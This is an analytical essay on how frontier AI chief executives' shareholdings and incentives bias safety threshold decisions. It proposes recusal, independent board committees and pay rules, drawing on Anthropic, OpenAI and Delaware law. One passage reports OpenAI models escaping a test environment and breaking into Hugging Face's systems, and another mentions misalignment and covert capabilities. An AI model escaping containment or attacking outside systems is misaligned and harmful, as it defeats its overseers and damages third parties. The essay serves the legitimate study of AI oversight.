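# Limiting chief executives' conflicts of interest in AI safety decisions: recusal, pay rules and independent judgement

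## Who decides on a risky model, and what that person stands to gain

Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, test new models for abilities that could contribute to a disaster. A model might help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, or speed up AI research so much that people can no longer keep track of the results. Many companies have published a safety framework, a policy on how the company assesses severe risks and who decides what to do about them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

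The frameworks are meant to guide threshold decisions, which settle whether a model's dangers have reached a set level and whether its safeguards are sufficient to train, use or release it. At Anthropic and at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, the chief executive makes or helps make these decisions. Chief executives usually own shares in their companies and are responsible for revenue, and a threshold decision can affect both revenue and the value of those shares. This is a conflict of interest, meaning a personal stake that could bias a judgement the person owes to others. The term does not imply wrongdoing, since someone can have a conflict of interest for years without ever letting it influence a decision.

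In an ordinary company, the chief executive usually answers to the shareholders, so one who owns shares at least wants what they want. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must by law balance profit with a stated public purpose. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its application to sell shares to the public, lists three things to balance: the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and the long-term benefit of humanity. A large shareholding ties a chief executive's own interests only to the first of these.

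### One release, two answers

Anthropic introduced two models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November 2026, according to its *Announcements* page. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two statements Anthropic made within two days about its threshold for automated research, the point at which AI systems dramatically accelerate the development of further AI. In the system card, the document on tests and risks that accompanies a model, the company wrote that it did not consider Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In its amended share-sale filing on 10 November, it wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The statements are compatible because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction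 of the company's research. Anthropic also began its roadshow, a round of presentations to sell shares to investors, on the day of the second statement.

The threshold leaves a good deal to judgement. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company can treat it as met if its models could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost. It can also do so if it comes to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the usual rate, provided that automation is a plausible cause of much of the doubling and further acceleration is likely. In Anthropic's illustration, a normal year brings a 9-fold increase in effective scale (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms), so two years' progress in one brings an 81-fold increase.

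METR, a nonprofit evaluator with access to Anthropic's data, found the call close. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, the company's private figures implied a speed-up of 1.97, where the threshold is 2. On the illustrative numbers above, that is the difference between 76-fold and 81-fold growth in a year. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not yet crossed the threshold. When informed people with the same data can defend either answer, a decision-maker's stake in one of them can influence the decision, and nobody will easily detect it afterwards.

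None of this is evidence that the share sale swayed Anthropic. A company trying to reassure investors would be unlikely to declare a danger threshold met on the first day of its roadshow. But the declaration did not commit Anthropic to stop anything. At this threshold the company plans ambitious security research, close logging of its own AI development and systematic tests of its models' behaviour, but no automatic pause. A finding that obliged the company to hold back a finished product would be a harder test of its judgement.

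### How Anthropic decides

Section 3.4 of the policy sets out how Anthropic prepares and approves its Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months on the dangers of its models and the state of its safeguards. The company's own specialists assess the risks and write a draft. Colleagues then comment on it, looking for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for their views too. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff in charge of carrying out the policy. They make what Anthropic calls the "ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans for developing or deploying models. After approving the report, they send it, with their decision and the internal comments, to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body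 of trustees without Anthropic shares that elects most of the board.

Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with every release, but if it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed in public, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks. The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include approving decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the company's risk assessments.

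The two approve a chain of estimates. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) rests its argument about misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, on eight claims. One is that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", and another is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Readers can accept the evidence for each claim and still disagree about how much risk remains when the claims are combined.

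The board and the trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report, rather than only receive notice after the fact, when a marginal risk argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This is the argument that a model adds little to the danger other companies' models already pose. The requirement is sensible because almost any developer with strong rivals can make this argument, and it grows more persuasive as the industry as a whole becomes more dangerous. If Anthropic also judges the industry-wide risk to be high, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation.

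Section 3.4 has no rule for resolving a disagreement between the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. It also does not specify who decides whether a marginal risk argument has played a "major" role. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic gives judgement calls on interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people whose authority the exception limits. When a report does go to the board for approval, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, sits on that board, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, chairs it.

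These details matter more than they would have two years ago. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.1, the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable, and it tied each threshold to a required standard of safeguards. Someone still had to judge whether a model had reached a threshold, but the policy settled in advance much of what would happen next. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 to separate what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends to the whole industry, and it does not commit to following the recommendations if other companies don't. It found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models and now prefers to ask whether a developer can make a strong argument for safety. There are good reasons for this, since tests go out of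 date quickly, but someone has to judge the argument, and section 3.4 assigns that decision to the chief executive and one employee.

### Who decides elsewhere

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, covers the twelve companies that had published policies as of December 2025. The table shows the arrangements at four of them under the versions then in force: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework. Companies revise these documents often, and Anthropic has issued five new versions since the survey.

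| Company | Who decides, or answers for the risk | Conditions for halting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse the decision | Release and development |
| Google DeepMind | A corporate governance body, which judges whether the case for safety is adequate | Release and development |
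| Meta | A leadership team, after internal review | Release and development |
| xAI | Assigned "risk owners", who answer for reducing particular risks | Release only |

OpenAI's arrangement is the closest to Anthropic's. Its board has a stated power to reverse the chief executive's decisions, which looks like a firmer check than a right to prompt notice, though most companies' boards can overrule their executives if they choose. The practical difference is whether a release waits for the board. If it doesn't, directors with doubts must withdraw a product customers already use, and few boards will do that on the basis of an uncertain assessment.

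### What pulls on the chief executive

A chief executive making a threshold decision has three incentives to go ahead: the value of their own shares, the company's need for revenue, and the fear that a rival will get there first. Anthropic's stock market listing shows how large the first can be. On 18 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) priced an offering of 980 million shares at $83 each, with nearly all of them sold by the company for about $79 billion before fees. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports from the filing that chief executive Dario Amodei held about 240.6 million shares at the end of September, or roughly 1.4% of the company, including some options and share awards close to vesting. At the listing price, and before any sale in the offering, that holding was worth about $20 billion.

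Amodei's pay is small compared with the value of his shareholding. Dina (2026), in *Dario Amodei's 80% pledge is 'voluntary, revocable', Anthropic says*, reports from the filing that his pay for 2025 totaled $17,958,298. This included $654,167 in salary and about $2.7 million for personal security, but most of the total was stock and option awards. A change of seven and a half cents in the share price changes the value of his holding by as much as that year's pay. Amodei and the other co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes, which would leave him with about $4 billion, but the pledge is not legally binding. Reuters' *Anthropic's Amodei made US$18 million last year* (2026) adds that his annual salary doubled to $1.4 million in July, and that the board granted new share awards in 2026, some tied to staying with the company and others to the listing. The awards tied to the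 listing give their holders a reason to dislike anything that might delay it.

Even an executive who owns no stake in the company is under pressure to raise revenue. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, cited $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure from the filing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion on hand. Anthropic had positive cash flow in the first half of 2026, so it did not need each new release to keep operating, but commitments on that scale depend on years of rapid growth, which has to come from selling capable models.

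Rivalry is the hardest of the three to classify, because it is an argument as well as an interest. Anthropic argues in the introduction to its policy that if one developer pauses while others press on with weak protections, those others will set the pace and the more careful developer will lose its chance to do safety research. That may well be right, but it is also a convenient belief for a chief executive with $20 billion in shares, who may not be able to tell conviction from self-interest. OpenAI and Anthropic both show how easily the two coexist. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that within a single fortnight each company published a call for a global slowdown, released a new flagship model and filed to go public. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) makes the related point that whether people keep control of a model depends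 in part on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back.

### Two kinds of remedy

Boards and regulators in other industries have long dealt with executives who have conflicts of interest. Most of their remedies either give the decision to somebody else or change what the executive gains or loses by making it.

Moving the decision begins with recusal, which means that a person with a conflict of interest withdraws from discussing and preparing the decision as well as from making it. A chief executive who chooses which tests to run and edits the report on them has not recused, even if they leave the room for the vote. The decision should then pass to disinterested people, who have nothing material to gain or lose from the outcome. They may still care a great deal about the outcome and hold strong views on AI. An employee whose savings are mostly in company shares is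 not disinterested, however honest they are.

Changing executives' incentives largely means changing when their pay becomes secure. Companies give executives much of their pay in shares that vest, or become their own, over time. Under deferral, a company pays part of an award years after the work it rewards. Malus lets the company cancel or reduce deferred pay before handing it over, and clawback lets it recover pay it has already handed over. In a hypothetical case, a chief executive earns a $10 million bonus for 2027, of which the company pays $4 million at once and defers $6 million until 2032. In 2030 an inquiry finds that the executive concealed bad test results before a release. The company then uses malus to cancel the $6 million and clawback to demand the $4 million back.

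The two families address different pressures. If disinterested people make the decision, the chief executive's shares no longer influence it, whatever they are worth. But the new deciders may still worry about revenue and rivals, and they may depend on the chief executive for information. Pay rules leave the decision with the person who knows the company best, but they work only on money that the company still controls. In Amodei's case, that means new awards and any that have not yet vested, while Amodei already owns nearly all of the $20 billion.

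## Listing the interests and the decisions they touch

Before a board can take a decision away from someone with a conflict of interest, it has to know what interests people have and which decisions those interests could affect. It therefore needs a register of interests for everyone who takes part in threshold decisions, and a written list of the decisions that trigger a remedy. The board should settle both well before a contested release, because a chief executive who helps write the list in the week of a launch already has a stake in what it includes.

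### What belongs in the register

Anthropic's share-sale filing contains much of the information a register of interests would need for its seven co-founders, and Lichtenberg lists the details. Dario Amodei's 240.6 million shares include 2,185,400 options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price) and 639,500 share units due to vest within 60 days. Another 4.6 million shares are held in donor-advised funds, charitable accounts whose donors recommend where the money goes. He no longer owns those shares but still votes them. Daniela Amodei's entry includes about 264,500 options and share units that belong to her spouse.

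A register for threshold decisions would need more than the filing's ownership table. The table omits the exercise prices of the founders' options, and without them nobody can work out how much a fall in the share price would cost the founders. It also omits share units that vest after the 60 days, although these give an executive a reason to care about the share price for years. The table covers the people investors want to know about, but a board also needs entries for the safety officer, the specialists who draft the risk assessment, and any director who might take over the decision.

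Outside investments can matter more than shares in the company itself. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, holds no direct equity in OpenAI. But The Star's *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) reports that a lawyer for Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI, produced a document in court listing Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. According to GeekWire, Altman was also seeking energy supplies for OpenAI while chairing the board of Helion, a fusion power company. Altman testified that he had recused himself from key discussions with companies he had invested in. Recusal of this kind addresses the conflict over contracts, but a company that sells power or chips to an AI developer also gains when the developer trains and releases more models. An executive who has invested in such a supplier therefore still has a conflict when deciding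 whether to approve a release, even after staying out of the supply negotiations.

The list should include family ties even when the relatives keep their money separate. A director whose brother has $20 billion in the company also has an interest in a vote that could move its share price, so each Amodei's entry should name the other.

The register should also list charitable pledges, including those of junior staff. About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its share donation programme, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), and for longer-serving employees the company gives three shares for each one pledged. If a risk specialist has pledged 10,000 shares on those terms, a $10 fall in the share price reduces the value of the donation by $400,000, four times the loss on the specialist's pledged shares alone.

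### Decisions that trigger a remedy

The list should name events that other people can observe, so that nothing depends on whether the chief executive feels conflicted. Four kinds of decision belong on it:

- finding that a model has or has not crossed a danger threshold;
- accepting a safeguard as sufficient, or accepting a later date for it;
- overriding a warning from the safety officer, an internal team or an outside evaluator;
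- amending the safety framework.

The list should include findings that a model has not crossed a threshold, as well as findings that it has. A finding that it has not lets work continue, so it is the one a conflicted person has most reason to want. Amendments to the safety policy are easy to overlook because they don't concern a particular model, but a company can escape an awkward threshold by rewriting it. Anthropic's February 2026 revision, whatever its merits, changed the consequences of a threshold finding for every later model.

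Some decisions stop a listed event from happening. An executive can postpone a test, or conclude that a new model is not significantly more capable than the last one. At Anthropic, that conclusion means the company does not have to publish a separate analysis of the new model's risks. Such decisions should also be on the list, and someone other than the chief executive should decide whether an event counts as a listed one. If every minor update triggers a review, directors will start approving them without reading them, so it makes sense to exempt small changes to models that have already passed review.

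### What a delay costs the decision-maker

A hypothetical chief executive owns 1% of a company worth $1.5 trillion, a stake of $15 billion. The company delays its next model after tests reveal a problem, and investors cut its valuation by 5%, or $75 billion. The chief executive bears 1% of that loss, or $750 million. The personal loss is the company's valuation multiplied by the executive's percentage stake and the percentage fall. The table uses the same hypothetical company.

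| Stake | Valuation falls 1% | Valuation falls 5% | Valuation falls 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001% ($15 million) | $150,000 | $750,000 | $3 million |
| 0.1% ($1.5 billion) | $15 million | $75 million | $300 million |
| 1% ($15 billion) | $150 million | $750 million | $3 billion |

A chief executive's stake is easy to look up, but any estimate of how far the share price would fall is a guess. A 5% move is not extreme for a newly listed AI company. According to Canelakes, Anthropic's shares fell 8.5% on their second day of trading, from $97.17 to $88.91, which took about $2 billion off the value of Amodei's holding. But a fall that soon reverses costs little to someone who can't sell, and Anthropic's founders agreed not to sell most of their shares for up to a year after the listing. A lasting fall should worry them more, for example if a delay lets a rival take customers who never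 return.

The dollar figure also doesn't measure temptation very well. An employee with $15 million in shares and little else may feel a loss of $750,000 more keenly than the chief executive, who would still have $14.25 billion, feels a loss of $750 million. A register should therefore record roughly what fraction of a person's wealth is in the company, so that the board doesn't focus on the billionaires and overlook the staff who write the risk assessment.

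Owning shares gives an executive some reason to be careful, since a disaster would lower their price, but the reason is weak. Suppose a delay would certainly cost 5% of the company's value and a disaster would destroy all of it. An executive who thought only about the shares would prefer to release the model whenever the chance of disaster was below 5%. Few people outside the company would accept a risk anywhere near that high. The threshold is the same however many shares the executive owns, because a larger stake increases both losses in proportion.

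### Whether disclosure is enough

The simplest use of a register is to publish it and leave the decision with the chief executive. Disclosure is the standard response to conflicts of interest, and Loewenstein, Cain and Sah found in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on the subject includes it. The idea is that people who know about an adviser's stake will discount the advice accordingly.

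Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested disclosure of conflicts of interest with jars of coins, and Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the full results. The experimenters divided 147 students into estimators and advisers. Estimators saw each of six jars for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more the closer they came to its value. Advisers examined the jars closely and suggested a figure. Some advisers earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate, and others when it was high. The experimenters told only some of the estimators advised by the second group about the incentive to inflate.

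The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers with a reason to be accurate suggested $16.48. Those with a reason to inflate suggested $20.16 when the estimator didn't know about this incentive and $24.16 when the estimator did. Estimators who read the disclosure departed further from the advice, by about $2.50, but the advice had risen by $4. The disclosure was supposed to protect estimators, but their average error grew from $5.14 to $6.69.

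The design was flawed because people tended to underestimate the jars' value, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth. Cain and the same colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which 261 people priced four houses in Pittsburgh. Each adviser kept the same partner for all four rounds and had to write out any disclosure by hand. Advisers with a conflict gave advice that exceeded their own private estimates by an average of $31,351 without disclosure and $51,562 with it. Estimators discounted the advice more when they knew about the conflict, but not by enough, and they earned 87 cents a house instead of $1.37.

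Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined two reasons why disclosing a conflict of interest might make advice worse. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to discount what they say, or they may feel freer to mislead people who have been warned. Other experiments have found that disclosure helps, but Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that many of these experiments made it unrealistically obvious that the adviser was lying on purpose.

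Cain does expect disclosure to help experienced recipients who know how much to discount, such as institutional investors. A board of directors has little chance to gain that experience, because it sees few threshold decisions and seldom learns whether an earlier one was right. If a company releases a risky model and nothing happens, the decision may have been sound or lucky. Disclosure also had a better chance of working in the experiments than it has at Anthropic or OpenAI, because the estimators had the final say and could discount the advice they were given. When a chief executive makes the threshold decision, directors can use what they read in the register only by overruling the chief executive.

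### Trying to be accurate

Even a chief executive who sincerely wants the right answer may be unable to set the money aside. The advisers in those experiments may have been gaming a payment scheme, but *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports signs of bias among auditors who were offered nothing for approving a company's accounts. In the study, 139 professional auditors judged five ambiguous accounting cases. Those who imagined that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, against 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor, a modest difference.

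In a second experiment, 112 people took part in the sale of a fictional company as buyers, sellers or agents for one side. After advising their clients, the agents gave the experimenters a private valuation, with a bonus if it came close to that of a panel of experts, which was $14 million. Despite this incentive to be accurate, sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their figure by about $130,000, but it was $4.2 million below the experts' valuation.

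These private valuations did not differ significantly between agents who received a fixed fee, a share of the outcome or the hope of future work. The sums were only a few dollars, while the invented chief executive has $750 million at stake, so the result doesn't show that money is irrelevant. But even the agents on a fixed fee, who gained nothing from their side's success, gave valuations that favoured it. In a third experiment, where every agent received a fixed fee, 57% bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, and only 25% were right. A chief executive's confidence in their own objectivity is therefore poor evidence that they were objective.

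### Selling the shares or giving them away

Selling is the most complete way to remove a financial interest. Once the invented chief executive had sold the whole $15 billion stake and put the money into assets unconnected with AI, they would lose nothing if the company's value fell by 5%. But someone who plans to sell next month has a strong reason to hold back bad news until afterwards. Fixing the sale timetable long before any threshold decision reduces this risk. The board must also stop new share awards from rebuilding the stake. Anthropic's founders would also lose voting power if they sold everything. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) explains that each founder must keep at least 2% of the voting shares held at the listing to retain a say in the founders' controlling vote.

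A blind trust is a weaker substitute for selling. The owner hands assets to an independent trustee, who manages them without telling the owner what the trust holds. This works reasonably well for a mixed portfolio that the trustee can change. It does little for a founder with one very large holding, who knows what went in and can assume that most of it is still there. The trust removes that conflict only once the trustee has sold the shares and the owner knows it, a result the owner could have reached sooner by selling them directly.

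Charitable pledges are harder to assess. If the invented chief executive pledges 80% of the stake, $150 million of the $750 million loss is personal money and the other $600 million would have gone to charity. That greatly reduces the conflict for someone who mainly wants to be rich, but an executive who cares about the causes still has a reason to protect the whole $750 million. The pledge could even strengthen the conflict, because another $600 million would hardly change the private life of a person with $15 billion, whereas a charity could use it to treat a great many patients. People also bend their judgement more easily to help those patients than to get a bigger house.

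The Anthropic founders' pledge has this weakness and others. Canelakes reports that the Associated Press valued the pledge at $112 billion at the listing price, but the founders can revoke it and have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. The value of the gift depends on the share price until they give the shares away, and it still does afterwards if the charity keeps them. That may happen with the 4.6 million shares that Amodei has already put into donor-advised funds.

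The pledge would be stronger as an irrevocable gift, made now, to a body that sells the shares on a fixed schedule. After the sale, the founders' causes would have their money whatever happened to Anthropic. Letting somebody else choose the causes would reduce the conflict further, though it might also make founders much less willing to give. The current pledge reflects well on the founders' intentions for their wealth, but it is not a substitute for moving the decision to someone else.

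### What remains after a sale

A chief executive can have strong personal ambitions without owning shares, as Altman does. In *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*, Dina (2026) reports an interview in which Altman called it a mistake to have taken no equity, partly because people distrusted him for it. Asked whether he did the job for power, he said that this "would be closer to true", and he also spoke of having the world's most impactful job and of leaving a mark. A long delay that let a competitor overtake OpenAI would threaten these interests, and a trustee cannot sell them for him as they could shares.

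The job itself also gives a chief executive an interest in keeping up with rivals. On Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A finding that automated research has become too dangerous to continue would threaten that plan, so whoever runs the company will be reluctant to reach it, even without a personal stake.

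Belief in the company may be the most persistent influence, because it can be sincere and partly correct. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start their own company, and they have argued for more than five years that careful developers should stay at the frontier. They may have to doubt that argument, as well as their own model, to conclude that the model is too dangerous to release. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for the way professionals can be compromised without noticing. A register can record that someone founded the company or has staked a reputation on its strategy, but it cannot assign a monetary value to either. A board that wants a judgement free of these influences has to ask someone who neither built the company nor runs it.

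## Recusing the chief executive and handing the decision to a board committee

Most companies have directors who oversee the chief executive and don't report to the chief executive, so they are the obvious people to take over a threshold decision. The chief executive recuses themselves, and a special committee of disinterested directors decides instead. Boards have long used such committees when an insider wants to buy from, sell to or merge with the company. OpenAI and Anthropic both have a board committee for safety, but their chief executives still take part in threshold decisions.

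### The procedure

Suppose the hypothetical chief executive with the $15 billion stake wants to release a new model in June, and staff start planning the safety tests in March. Recusal covers the preparation as well as the vote, so it should begin in March. In general, it starts when work begins on any decision on the board's list. From then on, the chief executive stops directing that work but can still pause the model at any time. The financial interest mostly favours going ahead, so only permission to go ahead needs someone else's judgement.

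The chief executive may argue that a decision is not on the list, or that the interest is too small to matter. The disinterested directors should settle the dispute, with advice from a lawyer who does not work for management. The chief executive can argue the case to them but has no vote, and stays out of the original decision until they rule.

Such disputes will often be about what a recusal covers. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, in September 2026 while working as an adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The OpenAI Foundation said in *Paul Christiano joins OpenAI Foundation Board* that in his government job he would recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Including other companies' models makes sense because a bad result for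 a rival could benefit OpenAI. Altman's recusals over his outside investments were narrower, covering what he called key discussions with the companies concerned. OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its conflict policy, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the company's restructuring, so outsiders cannot tell who decided which discussions were key.

The committee should have at least three members and a named substitute, so that one absence or conflict does not leave a single person in charge. The board should appoint them for fixed terms before any contested release and pay them in cash, because shares would give them a financial interest in the decision. Members can have strong opinions. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing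 control of AI to an acceptable level. Holding that view does not give him a stake in the outcome. A director who had promised to reject every model regardless of the evidence would be unsuitable, however, because they would have prejudged the decision.

The committee also needs the power to refuse a release, because if it can only make recommendations, the chief executive still makes the decision. The company should not release the model without the committee's written approval, and the full board should not be able to reverse a refusal with the votes of conflicted directors. The committee can attach conditions to its approval, such as restricting the model to a few hundred customers for the first month.

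To use that power, the members need to know enough to disagree with management. They should choose their own lawyers and technical experts, and pay them from a budget that management cannot cut. They should also be able to question the testers without a manager present, order more tests and see the raw results, since even an accurate summary can omit a test that the team abandoned for lack of time.

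The committee can still hear from the chief executive, who may know more about the model and its customers than any director. The chief executive can submit a written statement and answer questions at a meeting, then leave before the members deliberate. The evaluation staff should see the statement and have a chance to correct it. Any private call to a committee member about the release should go in the record.

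The committee should finish that record before the release, because members who write it months later will already know whether anything went wrong. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) proposes that any override of a pause require a named decision-maker and reasons given in advance, so that a chief executive cannot "proceed first and explain later". The same rule is useful for ordinary approvals. The record should list the evidence the members saw, the advice they rejected and why, and any dissent.

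### What Delaware law asks of a committee

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware's courts have spent decades examining committees that were supposed to be independent. In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), Signal, which owned just over half of UOP, bought out the other shareholders at $21 a share. Two Signal executives who also sat on UOP's board had used UOP's information to prepare a study, which concluded that Signal would do well even at $24, but UOP's outside directors never saw it. The Delaware Supreme Court found that Signal had not dealt fairly, and remarked that the outcome might have been entirely different if an independent committee had negotiated for UOP. It also held that people who sit on two boards owe full loyalty to both companies.

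A committee helps only if its members do the work. In *Kahn v. Tremont* (1997), Tremont bought shares from a company that, like Tremont, was under the influence of the investor Harold Simmons. Tremont had appointed three outside directors to examine the deal, but two of them left most of the work to the third, who had earlier worked for Simmons's companies. The committee's advisers also had ties to his businesses. The court gave the committee no weight and required the defendants to prove that the deal was fair.

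*In re Match Group* (2024) concerned a committee in which one of three members had long-standing ties to the controlling shareholder. The Delaware Supreme Court held that every member had to be independent for the committee to earn the defendants more lenient treatment in court. Delaware's legislature relaxed this rule in March 2025 by amending section 144 of its company law. In a deal with a controlling shareholder, approval by a majority of the committee's disinterested members can now be enough if they act in good faith, know the material facts and have the power to reject the deal. When a deal is with a director or officer and most of the board has a conflict, the committee needs at least two members, each of whom the board has found to be disinterested.

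A board that adopts recusal voluntarily can choose the stricter *Match* standard. The committee's independence matters more for a model release than for a merger. After a merger, a court can compare the price with what the company was worth and award money to shareholders who received too little. But nobody can calculate a fair price for releasing a dangerous model, and damages may come too late to help the people it harms.

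Delaware law doesn't require a chief executive to recuse themselves from a decision about a product release. Section 144 only sets out how insiders can protect a deal from legal challenge, and its definition of a material interest excludes benefits that shareholders receive generally. The invented chief executive would lose $750 million if a delay cut the company's value by 5%, but every other shareholder would lose 5% too, so the law treats their interests as the same. In a public benefit corporation, under section 365, owning shares does not by itself give directors a conflict when they balance profit against the public purpose, unless it would also do so in an ordinary company.

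These rules are reasonable for protecting shareholders from insiders, but they don't protect the public from a decision that benefits both. A bonus paid only if the model launched by June would look more like a conflict under section 144, because other shareholders would not share in it. The company has to write its own recusal rule to cover the much larger interest that comes from owning stock, or a regulator has to require one.

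### The duty to watch over safety

Delaware law requires directors to make a good-faith effort to oversee the company's most important risks. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) arose after ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries caused a listeria outbreak in which three people died. A shareholder sued, alleging that the board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for hearing about it, even though managers had received worrying reports. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed because food safety is among the most important risks for a company that makes only ice cream.

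In 2021, Delaware's Court of Chancery allowed a similar claim against Boeing's directors to proceed after two crashes of the 737 MAX had killed 346 people. The plaintiffs alleged that no board committee was directly responsible for aircraft safety, that the board did not discuss it regularly, and that the directors treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem. The parties then settled for $237.5 million.

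Neither ruling was a final judgment on the facts, and the standard for liability is high, because a plaintiff has to show bad faith rather than poor judgement. But the cases give directors of an AI company a reason to insist on regular safety reports whose contents the chief executive does not select. They don't require the board to take over release decisions, so a board could review safety reports every month, keep good minutes and still leave every decision to a chief executive with $15 billion at stake.

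### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, led it, and Altman, the chief executive, was a member. Roth reported in *OpenAI has a new safety team* that two other directors, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, also joined, and that the committee's job was to make recommendations. A committee that included the chief executive could hardly be an independent check on him. Altman had left by mid-September, when the board gave the committee authority to oversee the company's safety practices in developing and deploying models.

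The committee gained firmer legal backing in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions for not objecting to the change. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) keeps the committee within the nonprofit and confirms that it can halt a release even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit it. A contract between the Foundation and the company must also give the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company, but can observe all meetings of the company's board and board committees and receives the information the company's directors regularly get.

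The most unusual condition is that OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission when they deal with safety and security. This condition appears in both the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California agreement. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests, so they can't defend a risky release by pointing to the revenue it would bring.

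This improves on a public benefit corporation's ordinary balancing of profit and purpose. But telling people to ignore an interest doesn't remove its influence. In the company-valuation experiment, the agents favoured their own side despite a bonus for accuracy. The condition is also written for the company's board and the committee, and it is less clear whether it binds Altman when he approves a release as chief executive.

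There is some evidence that the committee uses its power. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for information before a "final review" had delayed models on many other occasions. Kolter also said that nobody had pushed back. His testimony suggests that the committee does review models before release, which its written powers alone wouldn't show. The public doesn't know which models it delayed, for how long or at what cost, so the testimony doesn't show whether the committee could hold back an expensive release against Altman's wishes.

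In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain reports that on 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the models crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company fixed the server and resumed the tests three days later. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee. A recusal rule that covered only releases would not have applied to these decisions, because they were about running an unreleased model.

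The committee also has a lot to cover. Kolter told the Associated Press, in an interview published by Fortune (2025), that its concerns went beyond catastrophes to the "entire swath" of safety and security issues, and the article gives the example of a chatbot that harms people's mental health. The committee had four members at the time. They serve part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had dedicated staff to help them. The California agreement entitles the Foundation to the company's staff and resources where it reasonably needs them, and lets the Foundation's board make the final decision in a dispute. The committee should use these terms to ask for a permanent technical team.

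### Anthropic's safety and risk committee

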